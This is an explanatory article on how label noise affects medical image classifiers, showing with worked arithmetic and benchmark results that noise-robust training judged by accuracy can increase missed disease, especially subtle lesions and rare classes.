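# Label-noise robustness and clinical safety in medical image classifiers, and what cost-sensitive training changes

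## What is label noise, and what does noise-robust training promise?

A medical image classifier is a program that assigns an image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, to a diagnostic category. Most current ones are deep neural networks. Developers give the network thousands of images, each labeled with a diagnosis, and a training procedure adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match the labels. Label noise means errors in those labels, not grain or blur in the image, although blur can lead to a wrong label. The noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong.

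Noise-robust training refers to methods that aim to keep a classifier's performance high despite errors in the training labels. In medicine, the choice of performance measure matters because calling a diseased patient healthy usually does more harm than calling a healthy patient diseased, since the first mistake delays treatment and the second leads to a further test. A training method could keep the total number of mistakes steady while increasing one kind and reducing the other.

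### Where wrong labels come from

Medical images, unlike photographs of cats, need to be labeled by qualified physicians, whose time is expensive and who often disagree, as Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) puts radiologists' day-to-day error rate at 3–5%, and the discrepancy rate between readers near 25% in certain tasks. When two readers disagree about a diagnosis, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone does not show which.

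Readers also disagree more about some patients than others. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017) compared retinal specialists and general ophthalmologists on diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. Disagreement was more common when the final consensus was referable disease, meaning disease serious enough to refer the patient to a specialist. The ophthalmologists' majority grade was too mild in 22 cases (11.4%) and too severe in 14 (7.3%), so the errors leaned towards missed disease, though the counts are small.

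Expert consensus only approximates the truth, and biopsy comes closer. In *Typicality- and instance-dependent label noise-combating*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2024) had biopsy results for 152 colonoscopy videos showing three types of polyp. Judged against those results, an expert mislabelled 35.5% of the videos and a beginner 50%. The task was to tell the types apart by eye, so these figures don't measure how often polyps are missed.

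Many labels do not come from specialists. In the nationwide eye-screening programme examined in *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), some of the regional graders were trained nurses or technicians. The effect of such grading on a training set can be studied with DRTiD, a public dataset of 3,100 retinal photographs from 1,550 eyes. In *Cross-Field Transformer for Diabetic Retinopathy Grading on Two-field Fundus Images*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2022) had three ophthalmologists grade every photograph on a five-step severity scale, with a more senior expert settling disagreements. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) train classifiers on the grades that community health workers had earlier given the same photographs, and test the classifiers against the expert consensus.

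Many of the DRTiD training labels are wrong. *QMix* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,698 training images, of which 850 (31.5%) are good photographs with a wrong grade and 698 (25.8%) are too poor to grade reliably. The original release had 2,000 training images, exactly 698 fewer, so the poor photographs were probably filtered out of it. If so, 850 of the 2,000 gradable images (42.5%) had a wrong grade. The grades are on a five-step scale, and "wrong" includes a grade that is one step off.

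The training labels in CheXpert, a dataset of 224,316 chest radiographs from 65,240 patients, come from radiology reports. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (*CheXpert*, 2019) wrote a program that searches the summary of each report for mentions of 14 observations, then applies rules to mark each one as positive, negative or uncertain. For example, it marks "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as uncertain. If the summary does not mention a condition, the program leaves the label blank. A blank is weak evidence that the condition is absent, because a radiologist may well leave out a finding that is old or irrelevant. The paper's tally of the training labels nevertheless appears to count blanks as negatives, since it lists 171,014 negatives for "No Finding", a category for which the program produces only positives and blanks. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) is an attempt to close the gap between labels drawn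 from reports and labels that radiologists give when they look at the image.

The uncertain labels are a bigger problem than they sound. For pneumonia they outnumber the positive ones by more than three to one (8.34% of studies against 2.44%), and for consolidation, a filling of the air spaces in the lung, by nearly two to one (12.78% against 6.78%). Irvin and colleagues tried five ways of handling them:

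- leave them out of training
- call them all negative
- call them all positive
- let a first model fill them in
- make "uncertain" a class of its own

No single way of handling uncertain labels worked best for every condition. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, treating them as positive gave an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.811 for treating them as negative. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. For consolidation, treating them as negative did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Radiologists often write that a shadow may be "atelectasis versus consolidation", and when experts reviewed such images they often settled on atelectasis.

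Ma and colleagues nonetheless treat every uncertain label as negative, which they describe as standard practice. *GreenRFM* (2026), a study of radiology models, deliberately applies the same conversion as a stress test and describes it as simulating "conservative under-annotation". For pneumonia, CheXpert has 4,576 positive and 15,658 uncertain studies. To estimate the effect roughly, suppose that one in ten of the uncertain studies really shows pneumonia and that every other label is right. Then about 1,566 diseased studies are labeled healthy, a quarter of all the diseased ones. If half of the uncertain studies show pneumonia, the share rises to 63%, still with no healthy study labeled diseased.

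Datasets like this often come with a smaller set whose labels experts have checked. CheXpert has a test set of 500 studies that radiologists read directly, and *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) describes a large, automatically labelled pneumonia dataset paired with a small one that experts have verified.

### Three kinds of label noise

Take 1,000 training images, of which 100 show disease.

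Under symmetric noise, diseased and healthy images are mislabelled at the same rate. If that rate is 10% in a training set of 100 diseased and 900 healthy images, 10 diseased images are labelled healthy and 90 healthy images are labelled diseased. Half of the 180 images labelled diseased are then actually healthy. Researchers usually produce this kind of noise themselves, by flipping correct labels at random.

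Class-conditional noise has a separate rate for each true class. ρ+ is the share of diseased images labelled healthy, and ρ− is the share of healthy images labelled diseased. With ρ+ at 30% and ρ− at 2%, 30 diseased images are labelled healthy and 18 healthy ones are labelled diseased. The overall noise rate is 4.8%, less than half the rate in the symmetric example, but three times as many diseased images have the wrong label. The pneumonia calculation above is an extreme case, with ρ− at zero.

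Instance-dependent noise also varies from image to image within a class. Suppose 50 of the 100 diseased images show an obvious lesion and 50 a subtle one, and the labellers miss 2 of the obvious lesions and 28 of the subtle ones. ρ+ is still 30%, but the two rates don't show that nearly all the errors fall on the subtle lesions. Real errors look more like this. Gao and colleagues compared several sorts of artificial noise with the labels their polyp expert had given, on a scale from 0 for identical labels to 1 for complete disagreement. Noise aimed at atypical lesions scored 0.344 and symmetric noise 0.464, so the first was closer to the expert's labels, though neither was a close match.

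The machine-learning literature also uses the term "asymmetric noise", but its meaning varies, so "class-conditional" is safer. In *QMix*, "asymmetric noise" refers to wrong labels drawn in proportion to how common each class is. In Ma and colleagues, the formulas for symmetric and asymmetric noise coincide when there are only two classes, because both divide the noise rate by the number of wrong classes available, which is then one. Each image has only one possible wrong label in that case, but the two classes can still be mislabelled at different rates, so the noise is symmetric only if ρ+ equals ρ−.

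### Why deep networks are vulnerable

A large network can fit almost any set of labels, even random ones, but it learns the general pattern first. Correctly labelled images of the same disease push the parameters in roughly the same direction, while randomly flipped labels push in conflicting directions and largely cancel out. Once the network fits most images well, those whose labels it still fails to predict are mostly mislabelled. Further training then fits these labels one by one, which researchers call memorisation.

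Ma and colleagues tested the effect of label noise on PathMNIST, a nine-class set of tissue images from colorectal cancer slides. They flipped half the training labels at random and trained a network with ordinary methods. Its accuracy on correctly labelled test images peaked at 93.8% but averaged 52.3% over the final part of training. On DRTiD, which has real label errors, Hou and colleagues found that quadratic weighted kappa fell from 72.0 to 51.3 with ordinary training. This score measures agreement and penalises larger grading errors more heavily. They also found that the network fitted the mislabelled poor-quality photographs before the mislabelled good-quality ones.

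Stopping at the peak requires knowing where the peak is, and the surest way to find it is with a set of correct labels. Stopping there can also fail if labellers keep missing the same sort of subtle lesion, because their errors are consistent and the network can learn early on, as a general pattern, that subtle lesions are healthy. When Ma and colleagues replaced the random flips on PathMNIST with instance-dependent ones at the same 50% rate, even the peak was only 76.6%.

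### Four families of remedy

Ma and colleagues sort existing methods into four groups. One group, noise-rate modelling, estimates how often each true class receives each label and uses the estimates to correct the training signal. The estimates are hard to get without some images whose true class is certain.

Robust losses change the penalty for a prediction that differs from its label, so that a single wrong label affects the network less. Ma and colleagues group them with other methods that limit memorisation, such as restricting which parameters may change.

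Sample selection trains only on images whose labels look right, usually the ones the network fits easily, and most versions require the noise rate in advance. Semi-supervised relabelling keeps the images with suspect labels but replaces those labels with the network's predictions.

### What the methods promise

To see what these methods promise, it helps to lay out what a yes-or-no test can get right and wrong. There are four outcomes. A diseased patient whom the classifier flags is a true positive, and one whom it calls healthy is a false negative, or miss. A healthy patient whom it flags is a false positive, and one whom it clears is a true negative. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients flagged, specificity the share of healthy patients cleared, and accuracy the share of all patients classified correctly. Here are two invented classifiers tested on the same 1,000 patients, 100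 of them diseased:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 50 |
| False negatives (misses) | 20 | 50 |
| False positives | 45 | 15 |
| True negatives | 855 | 885 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 95% | 98.3% |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 93.5% |

The two have the same accuracy, and B misses 30 more diseased patients. The reason is in the arithmetic. If π is the share of patients who are diseased, then

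accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity.

With π at 10%, specificity counts nine times as much as sensitivity. A rule that cleared every patient without looking would score 90%.

The promise of noise-robust training is about the bottom row of the table. Gao and colleagues describe the aim of the field as training on noisy labels while achieving high accuracy on well-annotated test sets. The formal version is just as specific. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) considers two classifiers, one that minimises the average loss on clean labels (f_clean) and one that minimises it on noisy labels (f_noisy). Training with that loss is noise-tolerant if

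P[f_clean(x) = y] = P[f_noisy(x) = y],

where x is an image and y its true label. In words, the classifier trained on wrong labels is right as often as the one trained on correct labels. If the two classifiers make identical predictions, the equation obviously holds, and then sensitivity is safe as well. The converse fails. Classifiers A and B satisfy the equation and differ on at least 60 patients.

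In October 2026, researchers still measured robustness to label noise by accuracy. Epa, Epa and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits*, attached a small simulated quantum circuit to a standard image network, expecting the circuit's smooth outputs to make wrong labels harder to fit. With half the PathMNIST training labels flipped at random, the system scored 89.75% on the test images, only slightly below its 90.94% with clean labels. A control with an ordinary layer in place of the circuit dropped to 78.96%. This is an impressive result for accuracy under symmetric noise.

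The same paper also reports measures other than accuracy, because several of its datasets have classes of very uneven size. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin lesion images in seven classes, accuracy fell from 75.2% with clean labels to 69.3% with half the labels wrong. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers within each class (for two classes, the average of sensitivity and specificity), was 44.7%. Epa and colleagues write that the rare lesion categories are "largely missed" and that their claim of robustness does not extend to datasets with uneven classes. They discuss this in one paragraph near the end, and the abstract reports only accuracy.

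## Which errors does a proof of noise robustness cover?

The standard proofs of noise robustness cover the total number of errors, in which a missed tumour and a needless biopsy count the same. They show that symmetric label noise does not change which classifier is most accurate. The guarantee no longer holds if labellers mislabel diseased images more often than healthy ones, or if a missed tumour counts for more than a needless biopsy.

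### What noise does to the disease probability

Write η(x) for the disease probability, the true probability that an image with features x comes from a diseased patient. A training set with wrong labels does not reveal η(x). It reveals how often images like x carry the label "diseased", a share written η̃(x). An image can get that label in two ways. Either the patient is diseased and the labeller is right, which has probability (1 − ρ+)η(x), or the patient is healthy and the labeller is wrong, which has probability ρ−(1 − η(x)). Adding the two gives

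η̃(x) = (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)η(x) + ρ−.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels*, base their analysis on this relation and require ρ+ + ρ− to be below 1. If the sum is exactly 1, diseased and healthy images are labeled "diseased" equally often, so the labels carry no information about disease. The noisy probability rises linearly from ρ− for a certainly healthy image to 1 − ρ+ for a certainly diseased one. With ρ+ at 30% and ρ− at 2%, it ranges from 0.02 to 0.70.

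Now suppose a classifier has learned η̃ and flags an image when η̃(x) exceeds a threshold t. Rearranging the relation, it flags when

η(x) > (t − ρ−) / (1 − ρ+ − ρ−).

The right-hand side is the threshold that the classifier effectively applies to the true disease probability. Most of what follows comes from putting numbers into this expression.

### Why symmetric noise leaves accuracy alone

A classifier makes the fewest errors when it flags every image in which disease is more likely than not, so the best threshold for accuracy is one half. Under symmetric noise at any rate ρ below 50%, a threshold of one half on the noisy probability corresponds to a threshold of (½ − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ) on the true probability, which is also one half. At a noise rate of 30%, for example, an image with a disease probability of 0.8 has a noisy probability of 0.62, and an image at 0.4 moves to 0.46. Both move closer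 to one half, but neither crosses it. The most accurate classifier for the noisy labels is therefore also the most accurate one for the true labels.

Robust losses reach the same result by another route. Take a loss whose penalties for a given prediction, one for each possible label, always add up to the same constant C. Symmetric noise swaps the correct penalty ℓ for the other one, C − ℓ, in a share ρ of cases, so the average penalty is

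(1 − ρ)ℓ + ρ(C − ℓ) = (1 − 2ρ)ℓ + ρC.

That is the true loss scaled down, plus a constant, so the same model minimises both. Counting errors meets the condition, with C equal to 1, because any prediction is wrong under exactly one of the two labels. Natarajan and colleagues point out that the convex losses developers mostly use do not meet it.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved that the accuracy result still holds when the noise rate varies from image to image, as long as the rate stays below 50% and, for any given image, is the same whether the patient is diseased or healthy. The result would cover blurred photographs if the blur made both kinds of error equally more likely, but it would not cover labellers who miss disease more often than they wrongly report it.

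### When labellers miss disease

Suppose labellers overlook 30% of diseased images and never call a healthy one diseased, so ρ+ is 0.3 and ρ− is 0. The probability that an image is labelled diseased is then 0.7 times the probability that it is diseased, so a threshold of 0.5 on the first is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.714, on the second. The classifier therefore clears every patient whose probability of disease is between 0.5 and 0.714, although most patients in that range are diseased.

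In a group of 100 patients whose images all give a disease probability of 0.6, 60 are diseased, but only 42 are labeled "diseased". A classifier that fits those labels as well as possible classifies all 100 as healthy and misses 60 cases. With true labels, it would have flagged all 100, giving 40 false alarms and no misses. The label noise therefore lowers accuracy in the group by 20 percentage points, from 60% to 40%. In a group of 100 at 0.55, accuracy falls by only 10 points, but misses rise from none to 55. The closer a group's probability is to 0.5, the less its drop in accuracy reflects the increase in missed cases.

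A threshold of one half moves up whenever ρ+ is larger than ρ−. The pneumonia labels in CheXpert could be an extreme case, with ρ+ at 63% if half of the uncertain studies really show pneumonia. If the errors fell evenly over the pneumonia images, even an unmistakable case would have a noisy probability of 0.37, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would flag no one.

The same kind of noise distorts comparisons between trained classifiers. Classifiers A and B from the earlier table have the same accuracy. When both are scored against labels with ρ+ at 30% and ρ− at 2%, A agrees with 90.1% of the labels and B with 91.8%, so a developer who goes by the score would pick B, which has 30 more misses. These figures assume that, within each class, the label errors are unrelated to the classifiers' own errors. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) makes the general point that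 counting errors is not robust when the noise rate depends on the class.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

The cost ratio r is the harm of one miss divided by the harm of one false alarm. If η(x) is the probability that image x shows disease, flagging the image causes less expected harm than not flagging it when r × η(x) is larger than 1 − η(x), or equivalently when η(x) exceeds 1/(1 + r). If a miss is three times as harmful as a false alarm, the best threshold is 0.25.

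Symmetric label noise doesn't change a disease probability of 0.5, but it changes a probability of 0.25. *Cost Sensitive Learning in the Presence of Symmetric Label Noise* (Tripathi and Hemachandra, 2019) gives the simplest example. Every image has a disease probability of 0.2, and the noise rate is 30%. A miss costs 0.75 and a false alarm costs 0.25, so the cost threshold is 0.25.

- With true labels, 0.2 is below 0.25, so the best decision is to clear everyone. The expected cost is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15.
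- With noisy labels, the probability is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.38, which is above 0.25, so the best decision appears to be to flag everyone. The expected cost, judged by the true labels, is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20.

The decision has flipped for every patient, and the cost has risen by a third. The paper mistakenly draws diseased and healthy images from two ranges that do not overlap, which would make each diagnosis certain, whereas a constant probability of 0.2 requires images that carry no information. The conclusion also holds with the ranges as printed, because a certainly healthy image then has a noisy probability of 0.3, the classifier still flags everyone, and the cost rises from zero to 0.20.

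The constant-sum condition explains why this happens. It requires the two possible penalties for clearing an image to have the same sum as the two for flagging it, which is true only when both errors are penalized equally. With the unequal penalties here, the sums are 0.75 for clearing and 0.25 for flagging. Noise therefore adds ρ × 0.75 to the apparent penalty for clearing but only ρ × 0.25 to the apparent penalty for flagging, which makes flagging look better by comparison.

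Label noise can change which classifier looks best even when the problem is easy and the model is simple. Tripathi and Hemachandra show this with three data points on a line, two healthy ones at 3 and 8 and a diseased one at 12. Their classifier is a single cut on the line. A cut between 8 and 12 makes no errors, but with 42% symmetric noise and a cost threshold of 0.3, the cut that looks best lies below 3 and flags all three points as diseased.

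Their proposed solution is a weighted squared loss restricted to linear classifiers, which they state is robust to symmetric noise. This can't hold in general. If the data are i.i.d. and the images are uninformative, the best linear score is a constant. By the same arithmetic as before, that constant is negative when fitted to the true labels with their loss and positive when fitted to the noisy ones.

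In these examples noise leads to too many flags, which is safer than too few, but the direction of the error depends on the noise. The table, calculated from the formula above, shows the threshold effectively applied to the true disease probability when a developer sets the threshold that suits the cost ratio and ignores the noise.

| Cost ratio | Threshold set | Symmetric, 10% | Symmetric, 30% | ρ+ 30%, ρ− 2% | ρ+ 30%, ρ− 0% |
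|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.19 | flags everyone | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.10 | flags everyone | flags everyone | 0.12 | 0.14 |

For any pattern of noise, exactly one threshold stays unchanged, ρ−/(ρ+ + ρ−). Thresholds above it move up, causing more misses, and thresholds below it move down, causing more false alarms. For symmetric noise the unchanged threshold is one half, which is also the threshold that maximizes accuracy, so accuracy is unaffected. When ρ+ is 30% and ρ− is 2%, the unchanged threshold is 0.0625, so the classifier misses more disease than it should at any cost ratio below 15. Without some idea of the two noise rates, a developer can't tell whether the noise will cause more misses or more false alarms.

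### Balanced accuracy and ranking hold up better

Balanced accuracy gives the diseased and healthy groups equal weight, whatever their sizes. Its best threshold is the prevalence π, the share of patients who are diseased. With noisy labels, the best threshold becomes the share of images labelled diseased, (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)π + ρ−. The same formula converts a true probability of disease into a noisy one, so comparing the noisy probability with the noisy prevalence gives the same answer as comparing the true ones. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that class-conditional noise leaves the best classifier for balanced accuracy unchanged. For example, if 100 of 1,000 training images are diseased, ρ+ is 30% and ρ− is 2%, then 88 images are labelled diseased, and a threshold of 0.088 on the noisy probability is equivalent to a threshold of 0.10 on the true one.

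Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, put a formula to this. Let a be the share of images labelled diseased that are really healthy, and b the share labelled healthy that are really diseased. The balanced error (one minus balanced accuracy) then satisfies

noisy balanced error = (1 − a − b) × true balanced error + (a + b)/2.

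Under the noise just described, classifier A's balanced accuracy drops from 87.5% to 78.6% and B's from 74.2% to 68.4%. Both noisy scores are too low, but A still scores higher, whereas plain accuracy ranked B first.

This is an improvement for medicine, but the cost ratio it implies comes from prevalence rather than from harm to patients. A threshold equal to the prevalence π corresponds to a cost ratio of (1 − π)/π. Balanced accuracy therefore weights a miss nine times as heavily as a false alarm at a prevalence of 10%, 99 times as heavily at 1%, and equally in a training set that is half diseased. If the right ratio for patients is 3, the proof covers the wrong classifier in all three cases.

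It is hard to get a stronger guarantee without more information. Menon and colleagues also proved that, across all the noise patterns their 2015 paper considers, balanced error is the only measure with a unique best threshold that depends only on the noisy labels. This result doesn't rule out accuracy under symmetric noise, because the two noise rates are then equal.

AUC, which measures ranking, follows the same formula as balanced error. Under the same noise, a classifier with a true AUC of 0.90 scores about 0.81 against the noisy labels. The noise preserves the ranking because it transforms the probabilities along a straight line with a positive slope, which squeezes them together without changing their order. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) makes the same distinction for training. With suitable losses, a developer can optimise balanced error or AUC without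 estimating the noise, but minimising the ordinary error rate requires knowing how contaminated each labelled group is and how common the disease will be in use.

A correct ranking orders patients by risk but doesn't determine which of them need follow-up. That requires a threshold, and AUC can't be used to choose one because it depends only on the order. Suppose the cost threshold is 0.25 and an image has a noisy probability of 0.30. Under symmetric noise of 30%, the image is certainly healthy. With ρ+ at 30% and ρ− at 2%, its disease probability is 0.41 and the patient needs follow-up. The ranking and the AUC can be the same in both cases.

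To set the threshold, a developer needs either a set of correctly labelled images or the noise rates. The developer could also use the noise rates to correct the cost weights in a training loss. The 2015 paper shows that, under some conditions, the rates can be calculated from the noisy probabilities. If some images are certainly healthy and some certainly diseased, the lowest noisy probability is ρ− and the highest is 1 − ρ+. Estimates made this way depend heavily on the most extreme predictions of an imperfect model.

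### Limited data and imperfect models

All these results compare the best possible classifiers, which assumes an infinitely large training set. With a finite one, noise slows learning because it shrinks the differences in label probability between images. Menon and colleagues bound the effect on accuracy. If a classifier's error rate on noisy labels exceeds the best possible rate by some amount, its error rate on true labels exceeds the best possible rate by at most 1/(1 − 2ρ) times that amount, where ρ is the highest noise rate on any image. When ρ is 40%, that factor is 5.

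Rare disease also weakens the guarantees for measures that are otherwise robust to label noise. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) bounds the error in estimating the best attainable balanced error and AUC from corrupted labels that express a degree of confidence, such as the average of several readers' votes. The main term in the bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of images, so halving it takes eight times as many images. For balanced error, the bound is also divided by the share of the rarer class, which makes it 50 times as large for a disease that affects 1% of patients as for one that affects half. Actual errors may be much smaller than these upper limits.

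The threshold results also require a model that can learn the noisy probabilities correctly. A model that is too simple may be unable to represent them. Menon and colleagues cite Long and Servedio's earlier proof that linear models trained with a common family of convex losses can end up no better than random guessing under symmetric noise. Deep networks have the opposite problem, because a network that has memorised its labels no longer outputs the probabilities in the formulas.

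### When labellers overlook subtle disease

The assumption that fits medicine least is that labellers are equally likely to miss any diseased image. In the earlier example of 100 diseased images, labellers missed 2 of 50 obvious lesions and 28 of 50 subtle ones. Suppose that a good enough model could identify both kinds as diseased with certainty, and that labellers never mislabel a healthy image. If the 30 errors had been spread evenly, every diseased image would have a noisy probability of 0.70, and a threshold of 0.5 would catch all 100. With the actual errors, obvious lesions have a noisy probability of 0.96 and subtle ones 0.44, so the same threshold misses all 50 subtle lesions, although ρ+ is 30% in both cases.

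Balanced accuracy is no longer robust here either. Menon and colleagues show that this is true even in the mild case where each image's noise rate is the same in both directions. A true threshold of 0.25 corresponds to a noisy threshold of 0.30 for images with 10% noise and 0.45 for images with 40% noise. The true and noisy thresholds coincide only at one half. To apply any other threshold, a developer would have to know the noise rate of each image, which is much more than two averages.

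In the example with the 50 subtle lesions, the ranking stays intact because healthy images have a noisy probability of zero. In other cases, label noise can reverse the ranking. Suppose an image with a subtle lesion has a disease probability of 0.9, and labellers miss the disease 70% of the time when it is present. Its noisy probability is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A second image has a conspicuous but ambiguous shadow and a disease probability of 0.4, and labellers miss the disease only 10% of the time. Its noisy probability is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The patient who is probably healthy therefore ranks above the one who is very likely ill, and any threshold low enough to flag the patient with the lesion also flags the patient with the shadow. Training on more data with the same label noise would only reinforce this incorrect order.

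Menon and colleagues give conditions under which this kind of noise does not change the ranking. Roughly, labelling errors must be most common where the probability of disease is near one half and become rarer towards 0 and 1, and the rate of missed disease minus the rate of false positives must not increase as disease becomes more likely. These conditions are plausible when labellers struggle because the image itself is ambiguous. They fail when the image contains good evidence of disease that labellers tend to miss, and finding such evidence is one of the main reasons to build a classifier.

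## How can noise-robust training miss more disease?

The formulas above describe a classifier trained as if all its labels were correct. Most noise-robust methods instead estimate during training which labels are correct, usually by checking how well the network already predicts them. A poorly predicted label may be an error, but it may also be a correct "diseased" label on a rare condition or a faint lesion. A method that mistakes these correct labels for errors removes the hardest-to-find disease from the training set.

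### How small-loss selection works

The loss measures how badly a prediction fits a label. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the label. If the network gives an image a 0.80 probability of disease, the label "diseased" has a loss of 0.22 and the label "healthy" a loss of 1.61. Small-loss selection treats images with a small loss as correctly labelled and discards or relabels the rest before the network can memorise their labels.

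*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks side by side on small batches of images. In each batch, each network selects the images on which its loss is smallest, and the other network trains only on those. The share selected starts close to 100% and falls over the first ten passes through the data to 1 − τ, where τ is the noise rate. The networks swap selections because a network trained on its own would keep reinforcing its mistakes, and two networks with different random starting points should make different mistakes.

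Co-teaching averaged 91.3% test accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with half the labels flipped at random, compared with 66.1% for ordinary training. Han and colleagues also tracked the share of selected images that had correct labels. Their three datasets have classes of equal or nearly equal size, so neither measure could show what happens to a rare class.

DivideMix replaces the preset share with a cut-off that it derives from the losses themselves. As Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, describe it, the procedure runs as follows:

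1. Two networks warm up by training on all the images for a few passes.
2. For each network, the algorithm fits two bell curves (a two-component Gaussian mixture) to the losses of the whole training set. Each image gets a "clean probability" w, the probability that its loss belongs to the lower curve.
3. Images with w of at least 0.5 keep their labels. The others lose their labels but stay in the training set. The cut-off rises to 0.6 when 90% of the labels are wrong.
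4. Each network trains on the split made by the other. An image without a label gets a guessed one, the average of both networks' predictions. An image with a label gets a blend, w × label + (1 − w) × prediction.
5. The algorithm splits the data again before every pass.

### What a loss cut-off does to subtle lesions

The earlier training set has 1,000 images, 100 of them diseased, with ρ+ at 30% and ρ− at 2%. Labellers marked 88 images as diseased, 70 of them correctly. A network that has learned only how common each label is gives every image a disease probability of 0.088. At that point each "diseased" label has a loss of 2.43 and each "healthy" label a loss of 0.09, whether or not the label is correct, so any filter that discards high-loss labels would remove "diseased" labels first. A warm-up helps only if the network learns to recognise the disease during it, and a rare disease provides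 few examples to learn from.

Suppose that after the warm-up the network recognises obvious lesions but not subtle ones. It assigns a disease probability of 0.80 to the 50 images with an obvious lesion and 0.05 to all other images, including the 50 with a subtle lesion. As before, labellers missed 2 of the obvious lesions and 28 of the subtle ones. The table uses these invented probabilities to show the effect of a single cut-off at a loss of 1.

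| True state | Label | Images | Loss | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious lesion | diseased | 48 | 0.22 | keeps |
| Obvious lesion | healthy | 2 | 1.61 | discards |
| Subtle lesion | diseased | 22 | 3.00 | discards |
| Subtle lesion | healthy | 28 | 0.05 | keeps |
| Healthy | healthy | 882 | 0.05 | keeps |
| Healthy | diseased | 18 | 3.00 | discards |

The filter discards 42 images, 20 of which have wrong labels. The other 22 are all the subtle lesions that the labellers caught. No cut-off can separate these 22 from the 18 healthy images wrongly labelled diseased, because their losses are identical.

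Filtering raises the share of correct labels, the measure that Han and colleagues tracked, from 95.2% to 97.1%, but every subtle lesion left in the training set is now labelled "healthy". Before filtering, 44% of the subtle lesions and 2% of the healthy images were labelled "diseased", so a developer could have caught the subtle lesions by lowering the decision threshold to 0.25. After filtering, both shares are zero, so the labels no longer train the network to separate the two groups at any threshold. Co-teaching would do slightly worse because, given the true noise rate of 4.8%, it would discard about 48 images, which is more than the filter discards, and the extra ones would be correctly labelled obvious lesions.

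### Which images the methods discard in practice

Ma and colleagues observed this kind of loss directly. Their benchmark, LNMBench, compares ten noise-robust methods with ordinary training on seven medical datasets, under symmetric noise, instance-dependent noise and real label errors. For the instance-dependent noise, they drew most wrong labels from the classes most similar to the true one, as measured by a separately trained network.

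With 20% of this noise on DermaMNIST, a dataset of skin lesion images in seven classes, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled image of two classes early in training, and its final accuracy on both was zero. Correctly labelled images in these classes had higher losses than most of the mislabelled images in the dataset. Co-teaching kept nearly all the correctly labelled images in the largest class. DISC, which selects images by the network's confidence in their labels and relabels some of the others, lost every correctly labelled image of one class. Ma and colleagues number the classes without naming them, so it is unclear whether the rare classes that disappeared were cancers.

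Overall accuracy can hide an increase in missed disease. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, averaged over the last five passes of training. SCE limits memorisation through a robust loss, and CDR does so by restricting which parameters may change. PathMNIST, the colorectal tissue set, has classes of fairly similar size.

| Method | PathMNIST, 50% noise | DermaMNIST, 20% noise | DermaMNIST, 50% noise | DRTiD, real errors | Kaggle DR+, real errors | CheXpert, real errors |
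|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.5 | 80.0 | 55.4 | 46.4 | 65.6 | 37.1 |
| Co-teaching | 86.5 | 73.1 | 65.7 | 38.3 | 62.4 | 35.3 |
| DivideMix | 82.4 | 66.7 | 66.9 | 41.1 | 54.0 | 21.2 |
| DISC | 82.1 | 79.5 | 68.2 | 45.2 | 54.0 | 31.4 |
| SCE | 56.2 | 77.4 | 57.2 | 56.0 | 65.9 | 40.5 |
| CDR | 59.1 | 82.0 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 67.9 | 38.0 |

Selection clearly works on PathMNIST. On DermaMNIST, Co-teaching's overall accuracy is seven points lower than ordinary training's with 20% noise, but ten points higher with 50% noise. Even at 50% noise, Co-teaching is less accurate than ordinary training in most of the seven classes. Its lead comes from the largest class, so anyone who saw only the overall accuracy would conclude that Co-teaching handles heavy noise well.

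DermaMNIST and PathMNIST differ in many ways besides class sizes, so Ma and colleagues also thinned out PathMNIST until its largest class had 100 times as many images as its smallest. With 20% noise on the original set, all the methods they examined class by class beat ordinary training in every class. On the thinned set, Co-teaching and DISC still had higher overall accuracy than ordinary training (87.6% and 88.2%, compared with 82.5%) but did worse on the rare classes. CDR beat ordinary training in every class. This is the best evidence that class imbalance itself causes the problem, and that it affects sample selection more than some other remedies.

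Real label errors are harder still for these methods. Kaggle DR+ contains retinal photographs graded on the same five-step scale as DRTiD, with healthy as the first grade. On DRTiD, Co-teaching roughly matched ordinary training on the first three grades but failed completely on the last two, which are severe and proliferative disease if the numbering follows severity. On Kaggle DR+, Co-teaching failed on every grade but the first. In both datasets, DISC had the highest accuracy of the compared methods on the first grade but nearly zero on all the others, so grading every eye as healthy would have scored about as well as DISC or better.

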